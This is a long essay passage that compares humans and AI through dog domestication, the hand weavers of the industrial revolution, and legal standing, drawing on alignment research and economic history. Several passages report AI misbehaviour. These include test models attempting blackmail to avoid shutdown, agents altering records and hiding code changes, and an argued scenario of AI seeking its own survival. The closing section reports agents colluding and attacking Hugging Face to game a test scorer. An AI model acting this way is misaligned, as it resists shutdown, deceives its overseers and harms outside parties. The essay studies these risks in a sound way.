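If *b* is 20% and the tests catch 90% of the bad models, only about 2.4% of the models that pass are bad. If most of the bad models can recognise a test and the tests catch only 10%, the figure is about 18%, barely lower than before testing. Repeating the same tests would not help much, because the bad models that remain are the ones that can pass them.

Boudry and Friederich find this objection nearly circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. They add that developers would have to miss a gradual, Darwinian increase in selfishness over many generations. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating the selfishness. It is less useful for judging whether breeding makes AI safe, because a model could pick up an unwanted goal in some other way and keep it through every test.

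How much developers can change beneath the surface is partly an empirical question. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score on a training objective. This gives developers one advantage over breeders, because they can alter the network directly, while breeders must wait for a better puppy to be born. But gradient descent, too, can reward only what the objective measures.

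*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how such training affects a model's character. Earlier tests had placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would serve their goals. In one, an AI agent learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, so it could try to blackmail the engineer. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different materials, then measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

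| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

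The last row is the best evidence for the breeding claim. The AI in those conversations was advising someone else and had no shutdown to avoid or engineer to blackmail, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. It also improved the model's results on a broader audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's intended character, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of such documents persisted through later training.

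Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved behavior less in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never attempted blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it removes a symptom that developers could have used to detect a wider problem. A breeder would make the same mistake by rewarding dogs only for staying calm at shows.

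Some results suggest that an older character survives underneath, as the wolf does in the dog. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model then fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its initial training text, which included a good deal of science fiction. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Earlier training also affects what later training achieves. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could end up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

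Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models that are no longer current, and newer evidence is less encouraging. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic reported other failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to give models the behaviour their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over and others do not.

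Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers can therefore see less of that reasoning than before, unless researchers learn to read the model's internal activity directly. People trust a well-bred dog partly because it stays gentle in a strange house. Developers also select for docility, as Boudry and Friederich say, but they can't yet count on getting it in settings they didn't train for.

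### From the campfire to the collar

The argument that humans could become AI's dogs does not require AI to defeat anyone. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Matt Jones (2026) begins with wolves that lingered near human campfires for warmth and scraps. Nobody forced them to, but over many generations they exchanged freedom for comfort. Jones asks where the campfires of AI are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

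He describes several animal lives that people might come to lead. In the dog's life, AI orders the groceries, notices illness before any symptoms, and arranges company. The cat's life may include equally good care, but it differs from the dog's because people can do without that care. They can refuse AI's help and leave, as a cat goes out through a flap in the back door and spends the night hunting. Pet reptiles choose within limits that somebody else designed, caged birds are safe but too confined to use their abilities, and fish do well as long as the tank works.

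Jones's most concrete example is technology for older people. Sensors in the home can detect falls, learn someone's routine and call for help when it changes. Families welcome these systems, but they also define what counts as normal behaviour. His team at Swansea University worked with older people on an alternative that gave the data back to residents as heatmaps, physical objects and stories written by AI, so that they could interpret their own lives. Both designs monitor people at home, but they differ in who decides what the information is for. The lecture offers ways of thinking about the future and doesn't measure how many people already live like dogs.

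Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* goes further and argues that domestication is more likely than extinction. It reasons as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI system would want to go on existing.
2. It would know that it needs people, since without them nobody would pay for the servers or repair the cables that squirrels chew through.
3. It would expect people to fight back if it tried to kill them.
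4. It would therefore do better to reward human partners, who would come to depend on it and defend it.

The essay compares this with American highways that cut through neighbourhoods. Even people who regret the damage find the roads hard to remove, because so many others now rely on them.

The second step is the weakest. An AI system needs human repairers only until robots can do the work, and horses show what can happen to an animal whose owner no longer needs it. The first step also conflicts with the breeders' hope of producing AI with no wish to survive, because if they succeed, no AI system will be trying to keep anyone.

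People could still become dependent on AI even if it has no goals, as they did on roads. Much of the essay describes people using AI on other people. Banks use it to decide whom to refuse, police use it to search records of millions of car journeys, and a growing minority is shut out of flights and loans. The keeper in these examples is a bank or a government, and AI is the tool it uses to control people.

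### What counts as domestic

Boudry and Friederich's test, control of reproduction, belongs to a long tradition that defines domestication by human control and intention. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that this tradition fits the animals badly. Between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. Domestication also didn't usually begin with a plan. Dry rice farming attracted junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, towards people, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Large grains probably evolved because seedlings competed with one another in fields, not because farmers selected for a bigger harvest.

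Lord and colleagues instead define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that people have created. A population is domestic once it can no longer sustain its numbers anywhere else. Bed bugs are probably domestic by this definition, even though people don't want them. Horses are not, because herds can maintain themselves without people. A change in surroundings alone can make a population domestic, as would happen to wild honey bees if people destroyed the trees they nest in and left them only buildings.

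The two definitions often give opposite answers.

| Population | If domestic means that others control its breeding | If domestic means that it cannot persist outside an environment others made |
|---|---|---|
| Most house cats | at most partly domestic | domestic |
| Horses on a stud farm | domestic | not domestic, since horses can live wild |
| AI systems today | domestic | dependent, but closer to captive |
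| AI systems that copy themselves onto servers without permission | feral | still dependent while people run the servers |
| People who cannot manage without AI | not domestic while they choose whether to have children | domestic, if the definition covered people |

Lord and colleagues reserve "domestic" for populations that sustain themselves in the human environment, as sparrows do in a city, while captive populations need constant direct care. AI systems today look more captive than domestic because they need staff, electricity and repairs. If a system escaped and maintained itself on other people's computers, it would become feral by the first definition and more fully domestic by the second. A rat in a warehouse is also domestic by the second definition, and its dependence on people gives them very little control over it.

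Lord and colleagues would reject the last row of the table. They say domestication should not apply to humans, who create the human environment and so cannot be more or less adapted to it. Jones and the Mercatus essay therefore extend the word by analogy. This is reasonable if AI systems come to design and run the environment people live in. The junglefowl evidence also supports Jones's claim that domestication can start with a convenient source of food, without either side intending it.

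Whether both parties can be domesticated at once also depends on the definition. If domestication means control of breeding, AI systems would have to decide who has children while people still decided which AI systems to copy. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines an AI that breeds people for obedience, but gives no evidence that this will happen. Two-way domestication is much easier to picture if the word means mutual dependence. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them, for example, cannot reproduce without each other, though neither owns the other.

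*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could merge into a single "evolutionary individual", as simpler cells once combined into complex ones. It lists growing human dependence on AI among the early signs. According to heise online's *Research*, Hochberg, who worked on the study, says such transitions need not be threatening but often bring a loss of autonomy.

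### Who could manage alone

Even if each side depends on the other, one may lose less by leaving. That side then has the stronger position, whatever the arrangement is called. What each side would lose by separating is one of three things an observer could check.

| Question | Position today | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the other's reproduction? | people decide which AI systems to copy, and no AI system decides who has children | AI systems keep running copies that nobody approved, or choose their own successors |
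| Who selects for which traits? | developers train AI for obedience and honesty, with uneven success, while some employers use AI to monitor how staff behave | developers cannot tell what their training rewarded, or employers cannot change what the AI rewards |
| Who could survive separation? | people could, at a high cost, and AI systems could not | robots run the power stations and chip factories, or people lose the skills to manage without AI |

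The answers in the middle column mostly favour AI-as-dog. AI depends on people for power and repairs, which would soon stop if people stopped work. Offices and software companies would be in trouble without language models, but most of their staff learned their jobs before such models existed. That advantage shrinks as those people retire or fall out of practice.

There is some direct evidence that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something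 else may have caused part of the fall. It also covers only one task in one specialty, so it does not show that a whole population could become unable to look after itself.

Skill loss of this kind may be easier to reverse than domestication. A dog cannot become a wolf by practising, because it inherited different genes, but a doctor who has become careless with AI could presumably improve by working without it for a while. The loss becomes harder to reverse when new doctors learn with AI from the start and no one is left to teach them the older way. Human dependence could then pass from one generation to the next through training instead of genes, and much faster than it did in wolves.

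Hospitals and companies could measure this before it mattered. They could switch the AI off for a day at regular intervals, compare the quality of the work with earlier years, and record how long people took to recover their old standard. A group that recovers within a week can still do without AI, much as Jones's cat can still leave the house. If recovery takes longer each time, or managers begin to cancel the trials because they can't get through a day without AI, the group is losing that ability.

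## The industrial revolution: are workers the weavers, the coal or the eventual winners?

The industrial revolution is the only one of the four precedents in which machines took over people's own work, so writers who argue from it don't need an animal to stand in for the worker. Still, they have compared today's workers to at least three things in Britain between about 1760 and 1900. One is the hand weaver, whose earnings collapsed as factories took over the trade. Another is the eventual winner, who lived a generation or two later and earned much more. The oddest is coal. As engineers built steam engines that needed less and less coal for the same work, people burned far more of it.

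### Why most workers eventually gained

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace fears about machines from the 1760s onwards and find that the predictions of mass unemployment were mostly wrong. They give two main reasons. Early machines supplied strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or compute, so factories still needed people to repair machines, supervise work and keep accounts. Inventors also created new products and industries that economists of the time failed to foresee. A weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Working hours also fell, from about 2,950 a year for the average employee in the industrialized West in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998.

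Mokyr and his co-authors don't claim that this happened quickly. They write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with what workers produced. They also find it "frighteningly plausible" that AI will be different, because it may supply the abilities that earlier machines lacked. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* makes the same point, as Leontief did, and concludes that people would be left with their smiles and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do. The eventual winners gained because there was plenty of work that machines could not do, and nobody can infer from the nineteenth century whether that will hold for AI.

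### Sixty years of slow wages

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) measures the delay by comparing output per worker in Britain with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for changes in prices.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described workers living in misery while industrialists grew rich. In Allen's model, the new machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and owners saved part of them to build more factories. By the middle of the century they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and from then on wages rose along with output. If he is right, the owners' early profits helped to fund the investment that later raised workers' wages.

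Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using Allen's own method, he gets 39% instead of 46%. His more important objection is about prices. Suppose a mill's wages and the price of bread stay the same while the price of the mill's cloth halves. The worker can buy no more bread, but the mill must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. The worker is hardly better off, even though the owner isn't keeping a larger share.

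Something like this happened across Britain, because manufactured goods became cheaper while food did not. By the figures Crafts uses, output per worker grew by 38% between 1780 and 1840. Pay grew by 21% relative to the prices of what workers bought, and by 44% relative to the prices of what the country produced. He puts labour's share of national income at 59% in 1840, compared with Allen's 49%. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

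Other historians estimate that real pay rose by as much as 46.5% over the same sixty years, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds the most optimistic series convincing. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) follows Crafts and concludes that Engels' pause is a poor guide to AI. It attributes much of the hardship to high food prices, which it blames on war and tariffs on imported grain.

Crafts has the better data on who received the gains. The two accounts differ less on how workers lived, since even his figures show real pay rising by less than 12% in the fifty years after 1770. He considers that a good result because such fast population growth would probably have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. He also attributes the slow wage growth to slow technological progress. Steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and Economics Observatory dates the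 take-off in productivity to about 1820. If AI raises output much faster than steam did, neither Crafts's explanation for slow wage growth nor his evidence that workers kept their share will apply to it.

### How the hand weavers lost their living

National averages don't show what happened to particular trades. There is no real dispute that machinery hurt the weavers, and even Crafts calls its effect on some workers devastating. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe what happened to the weavers in detail in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

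The industrial revolution at first helped weavers, who turn yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so more weavers were needed. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could fit around family life, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. By one account, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week from about 1780 to 1800.

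| | 1806 | 1820 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 |
| Weekly earnings, in old pence | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| Power looms | hardly any | 14,150 | about 100,000 by 1833 |

A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat those earnings could buy. Averaged over the four foods, a week's income bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. By 1850 only 43,000 hand weavers remained.

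The power loom, the usual explanation, came too late to account for all of the fall in hand weavers' pay. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, while factory pay hardly moved, so hand weavers must have borne nearly all of the drop. Yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and early ones worked little faster than a hand loom. The number of hand weavers, however, had almost doubled since 1788. Much of the early damage probably came from newcomers crowding into a trade that anyone could enter, before the power loom destroyed it. The same could happen with AI, because people who lose office jobs will look for work that is quick to learn and could push down pay there long before any machine can do it.

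Many weavers kept working at home even after factory workers were earning more, some because they valued their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together, talked and sang at the loom and chose when to stop for a meal, all of which a factory job would end. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily.

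The collapse may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing that opinion, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". But Mokyr and his co-authors think that in the new chapter Ricardo treated the harm as a special case and still expected demand for labour to rise in the long run.

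Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation depends on the difference between average and marginal output. Suppose machines double the output of a mill with 100 workers. Average output per worker also doubles, but the owner decides whether to hire one more person based on how much that person would add. If the machines do most of the work, that may be less than before. Wages follow this marginal output, so they can fall while average output rises. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that to raise marginal output, employers have to find new tasks for people, as railways and heavy industry did after about 1850, and that workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share. They regard both as matters of choice, for AI as much as for cotton, since inventors could have aimed at machines that made weavers more useful.

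### What the machine-breakers and petitioners wanted

The Luddites of 1811–16 wanted different things in different places, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology. Mokyr and his co-authors write that those in Nottingham objected mainly to low pay and to how employers ran the trade. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed finished cloth, clearly set out to slow mechanization down. Parliament responded in 1812 by making the breaking of stocking frames punishable by death.

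The cotton weavers mostly petitioned Parliament. They asked for a legal minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. By 1818 and 1819 their frustration with Parliament had led them to demand the vote, and perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to support political reform. Soldiers broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. In 1835 a select committee took evidence from weavers and manufacturers and recorded the fall in earnings in great detail, but the Commons again voted down a bill to regulate the weavers' pay.

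Farm labourers did slightly better. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, they smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Mokyr and his co-authors call this one of the few cases in which political action slowed a machine's spread, though they think the rioters were just as angry about cheap Irish labour. Crafts cites later research that ties the riots more closely to the machines.

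After 1779, cotton spinners no longer rioted or tried to stop spinning machinery, because anyone it put out of work could take up weaving. But protest is a poor measure of displacement. The Economist points out that riots were more frequent later in the nineteenth century, when real wages were growing strongly.

### Why better engines burned more coal

In a March 2026 post, DeLong quotes a question Annie Lowrey asked readers of *The Atlantic*: "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" The steam engine replaced the horse but ran on coal. Lowrey answers that people can be both, because AI will affect different workers in different ways.

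The argument about coal comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in 1865 that Britain would run short of it. Others replied that better engines would make the supply last. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes Jevons calling this "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that economical engines make people use more fuel. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, and it has lasted longer than the forecast it was meant to support. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), Keynes thought Jevons's worries about coal were "over-strained and exaggerated".

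DeLong gives the efficiency of steam engines as 0.5% in about 1750 and 2% in 1800, so work that had taken 100 tons of coal could be done with 25. If people had wanted no more engine work than before, they would have bought a quarter as much coal. They bought more because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places, and demand for steam power eventually rose to well over four times its earlier level.

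Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price (ignoring the minus sign). Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses it to explain employment in American textiles. In his model, a new machine multiplies what each worker makes, and competition lowers the price in proportion. If output per worker rises by a factor of *k* and the elasticity is *e*, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

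*k*^(*e* − 1).

Employment therefore grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, and a machine then doubles each worker's output and halves the price of the cloth.

| Elasticity of demand | Yards sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13 (Bessen's rough estimate for cotton cloth in 1810) | 4,380 | 219 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
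| 0.5 | 1,410 | 71 |
| 0.02 (his estimate for 1995) | 1,010 | 51 |

The elasticity fell because people's wants changed as cloth got cheaper. Early in the nineteenth century, most Americans owned few clothes and bought more whenever the price fell. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. According to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth century. Machines kept improving, but people didn't need much more cloth, and production jobs in the main branch of the industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen finds the same rise and fall in steel and cars.

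Cash machines, a favourite modern example, are closer to the line between job losses and job gains than people usually suggest. Quartz (2026) retells Bessen's finding that they cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while banks opened 43% more urban branches. If both figures cover the same years, the number of urban tellers fell by about 7% (from 20 to 13 × 1.43 = 18.6 for each original branch), so the extra branches saved most of the jobs but not quite all.

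### When extra demand misses the worker

Elastic demand did not protect the hand weavers. Their earnings collapsed while people were buying more cotton cloth than ever, because power looms increasingly produced the extra cloth. Bessen's model assumes that technology makes each worker more productive, and he says that demand stops mattering once machines replace people completely. Better steam engines could increase demand for coal because they still burned it, but further improvements in engines no longer had this effect once ships and factories switched to oil.

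Bessen thought complete replacement was rare. He found that only one of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. But he was writing in 2019, before AI agents could carry out whole tasks on their own, and he limited his forecast to ten or twenty years. Andy Jones's experience at Anthropic has since shown that AI can sometimes meet all the extra demand by itself.

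Being the coal is also less of an advantage than it sounds. DeLong writes that each improvement in the steam engine raised the value of coal miners' work, but Acemoglu and Johnson's figures show that miners earned about the same daily wage in 1822 as in 1800, before adjusting for changes in prices. Steam engines used only a small part of Britain's coal in those years, so this isn't a full test, but it does show that an industry can expand without paying its workers more, particularly if it can hire women and children cheaply, as the mines did.

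In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) treats computing power, not workers, as the fuel. He argues that as long as there are more useful problems than computers can handle, computing power is expensive, and firms will pay people for work that saves some of it. Suppose that AI solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, that each solution is worth $1, and that it costs 30 cents to turn a messy need into a task clear enough for AI to try. Firms will keep preparing tasks until computing power is scarce, and the power needed for one attempt will rent for 80 − 30 = 50 cents. Firms would then pay a person up to 50 cents for each attempt saved. If preparing a task costs 90 cents instead, nobody prepares new ones, computing power sits idle and its price falls to zero.

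Garicano concludes that people end up like horses only if AI can work without a person, there is more computing power than problems to use it on, and new problems cost too much to prepare. His result is reassuring about whether people would have work, but a wage above zero can still be too low to cover a worker's living costs.

### Where the story stops

Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists comes from the time horizon they choose. In Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while wages rose by only 12%, which suggests that workers got very little from the industrial revolution. In the same figures, output per worker in 1900 was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and wages were 2.5 times theirs, which suggests that workers got nearly their full share.

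The weavers show the same thing within one trade.

| Period | What machines did to weavers | Their part |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1800 | spinning machines made yarn cheap, and merchants needed more weavers | coal |
| about 1815–1850 | power looms made cloth for less than a weaver could live on | horse |
| after 1850 | new industries hired the weavers' children and grandchildren | eventual winner |

A forecaster in 1800 could have seen twenty years of machinery and rising pay and expected more of both. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 54 when the recovery began around 1840, and may not have benefited even then. Workers as a group gained in the end, but the group's members changed over time, and it may be that nobody who was alive when the machines arrived gained.

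DeLong and Mokyr seem to put the good and bad periods in opposite orders. DeLong expects jobs that can make use of AI, such as software engineering, to resemble coal in the short to medium run, but thinks any given set of tasks risks going the way of the horse over longer periods. Mokyr and his co-authors describe early hardship followed by lasting gains. The two views are compatible because DeLong considers a set of tasks, which machines may eventually take over entirely, while Mokyr considers people, who can move to other tasks or whose children can. The views would conflict only if AI learned new tasks as fast as people did. Horses also had a good period, when railways brought them more work, but they had no new occupation to move to when it ended.

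### Workers and owners in 2026

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV (2025) told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* "in the context of the first great industrial revolution". He described the present as another industrial revolution, in which AI poses new challenges for "the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". *Rerum Novarum* is about the rights and duties of capital and labour, as America Magazine explains, so the comparison sets workers against owners and does not treat the machine as a party to the conflict.

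Leo XIII published the encyclical in 1891, when British wages had been rising for half a century and, on Allen's figures, faster than output. British workers were already winners in pay, but there was still much to say about hours, safety and the right to organise. Leo XIV's comparison could therefore hold even if AI doesn't cause mass unemployment.

Unemployment is low. The Economist reported in May 2026 that a record share of working-age people had jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that unemployment there was 5%. The United States employed more people than ever in industries that AI is supposed to threaten, such as law. Official American forecasters expected 5.2 million more jobs by 2034 than in 2024.

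Garicano cites payroll data showing that employment was falling among people early in their careers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But The Economist points out that American graduates have been struggling since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't be the whole cause. Experienced specialists look more like coal so far. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay had reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and the question of who is liable for mistakes, which still keep a person involved in each case.

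All this fits the weavers' history. Their numbers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their earnings fell by more than half, so an employment report from 1820 would have looked healthy too. MIT Stone Center (2026) uses that history to warn that higher productivity need not benefit workers. Record employment is good evidence that AI has not yet made human work scarce, but it is weak evidence about pay. To assess pay, economists would need to track wages in exposed occupations and in the jobs that people from those occupations move into.

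The Economist suggests watching whether American output per person grows faster than about 2.5% a year while real wages stay weak and profits jump, which would mean that owners were taking most of the gains. By one historian's estimate, output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than that since 1300. The magazine also expects any large loss of jobs to come in a recession, because almost all of the routine jobs that America has lost disappeared during downturns. A forecaster who checks only in good years could therefore miss the losses until they had happened.

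## Agency: which party can own, refuse and organise?

The usual objection to comparing people to the horses that tractors replaced is that people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them, strike or refuse to work with them, and vote to tax them or change the rules in other ways.

Leontief's caveat that people can reason and vote combines two advantages. Reasoning is part of agency, the ability to pursue goals over many steps and change course when blocked, while voting is part of standing, the recognised power to own, contract, refuse, vote or organise. A newborn baby has standing but almost no agency, because it can inherit a house long before it can plan anything. A migrant without papers may have the agency to plan a journey across a continent but no right to work or vote on arrival.

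The law can protect a party without giving it standing to bring a case. A British law of 1822 made it a crime to treat a horse cruelly, but a person had to take the complaint to a magistrate.

| Party | Agency | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | could balk or bolt, but could not plan against their replacement | none |
| Colonized peoples | full: they governed, traded, negotiated and fought | full under their own laws, but colonizers recognised only part of it and often withdrew that |
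| Domesticated animals | limited, though a cat can leave home | none |
| Hand weavers | full | could own looms and make contracts, but most could not vote, and unions were illegal until 1824 |
| People today | full | in democracies, most adults have all five powers, though many own very little |
| AI systems today | considerable on some tasks lasting hours or days, but uneven | none in law |

Horse numbers collapsed partly because owners decided whether horses bred, but no owner decides whether people have children. People also have ways to live without a wage, since they can own shares in AI companies or vote to tax those companies. Neither difference stops a machine from doing their work more cheaply. The objection that people, unlike horses, can own, refuse and organise is therefore strong against a forecast that people will end up destitute or few in number, and much weaker against a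 forecast that most of them will lose their jobs.

### Colonized peoples had both

The objection fails against the colonization analogy, because the people who lost their land could plan, own and organise. Tlaxcala negotiated its alliance with Cortés as one state dealing with another.

The Cherokee fought their displacement even in the courts of the country that displaced them. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, published a newspaper and hired lawyers to resist the state of Georgia, which wanted their land. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by a missionary, that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government did not make Georgia comply. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

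A vote or a title deed is worth something only while others recognise it and somebody enforces it. Anyone who expects standing to protect humans from AI therefore needs a reason to think that standing will last. A fairly good reason is that humans now run the courts, armies and tax offices that uphold their own rights, whereas the Cherokee depended on courts and soldiers that another people controlled.

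### Whether institutions will go on needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this advantage even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. They suspect that this dependence matters even more than deliberate steering. Governments paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order.

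If AI did most of the work, earned most of the taxable income and guarded the government, governments would have less reason to listen to people. Elections could continue but decide less and less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

Some invented figures show how strikes would lose their force. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 from people's work and spending and 20 from companies. A strike that halves people's contribution costs the government 40 units. Now suppose AI has taken over most work, so that 10 units come from people and 90 from AI companies. The same strike costs 5. A government willing to give up 15 units to end a strike would settle in the first case and wait out the strike in the second.

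Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes but weaken their position, since citizens would depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them. They see a similar problem with other remedies, such as regulating AI's influence on culture, which would give the state more control over what its own voters read and hear.

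They describe a milder and a worse outcome, each with a historical comparison. In the milder one, people live comfortably but control less and less of what happens, like many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose nations have little influence on the states around them. In the worse one, people are like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered for purposes they cannot understand. Both comparisons, to colonization and to domestication, put humans in the weaker role.

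Some of their evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income from sources such as oil sales. Such governments need less from taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. But Norway has remained a democracy since it struck oil in 1969, probably because it already had parties, courts and unions that could claim a share. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, but politicians in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs its citizens to work, and pensioners live among younger people who work and expect to retire themselves.

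*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But millions of people who are losing their income might vote for limits on AI, block data centres or riot. Any of these could slow AI down while governments and companies still needed these people.

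Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer: companies and states that hold back on AI will lose ground to those that don't, and AI companies can spend their growing profits on political influence, as tobacco companies did for decades. The disagreement is then about timing. People have the most bargaining power early on, when institutions need them most, but they also have the least reason to feel threatened then. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend unsupervised, which could reveal a loss of human influence even while incomes were still rising.

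### When AI is the tool or the work animal

In the reversed comparisons, AI is the party without standing, and its owners decide what happens to it. A hammer has no agency and a horse has a little, so people can usually control both. Events in 2026 showed that AI agents have considerably more agency than either.

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. It intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.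 Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) overstates the number of agents involved by putting it in the thousands. Its main conclusion, that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, is sounder.

The agents clearly had agency as defined above. They worked towards a goal for days, tried other routes when one failed, and divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the rest. At least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A horse may also refuse a jump, but horses have never organised to deceive whoever was measuring their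 work, as these agents did.

The agents organised even though they had no right to. People have done the same. In 1791 the law of the French colony of Saint-Domingue treated most of its inhabitants as property, yet they organised a revolt that led to an independent Haiti. An AI system's lack of legal rights therefore does not guarantee that it will stay under its owner's control.
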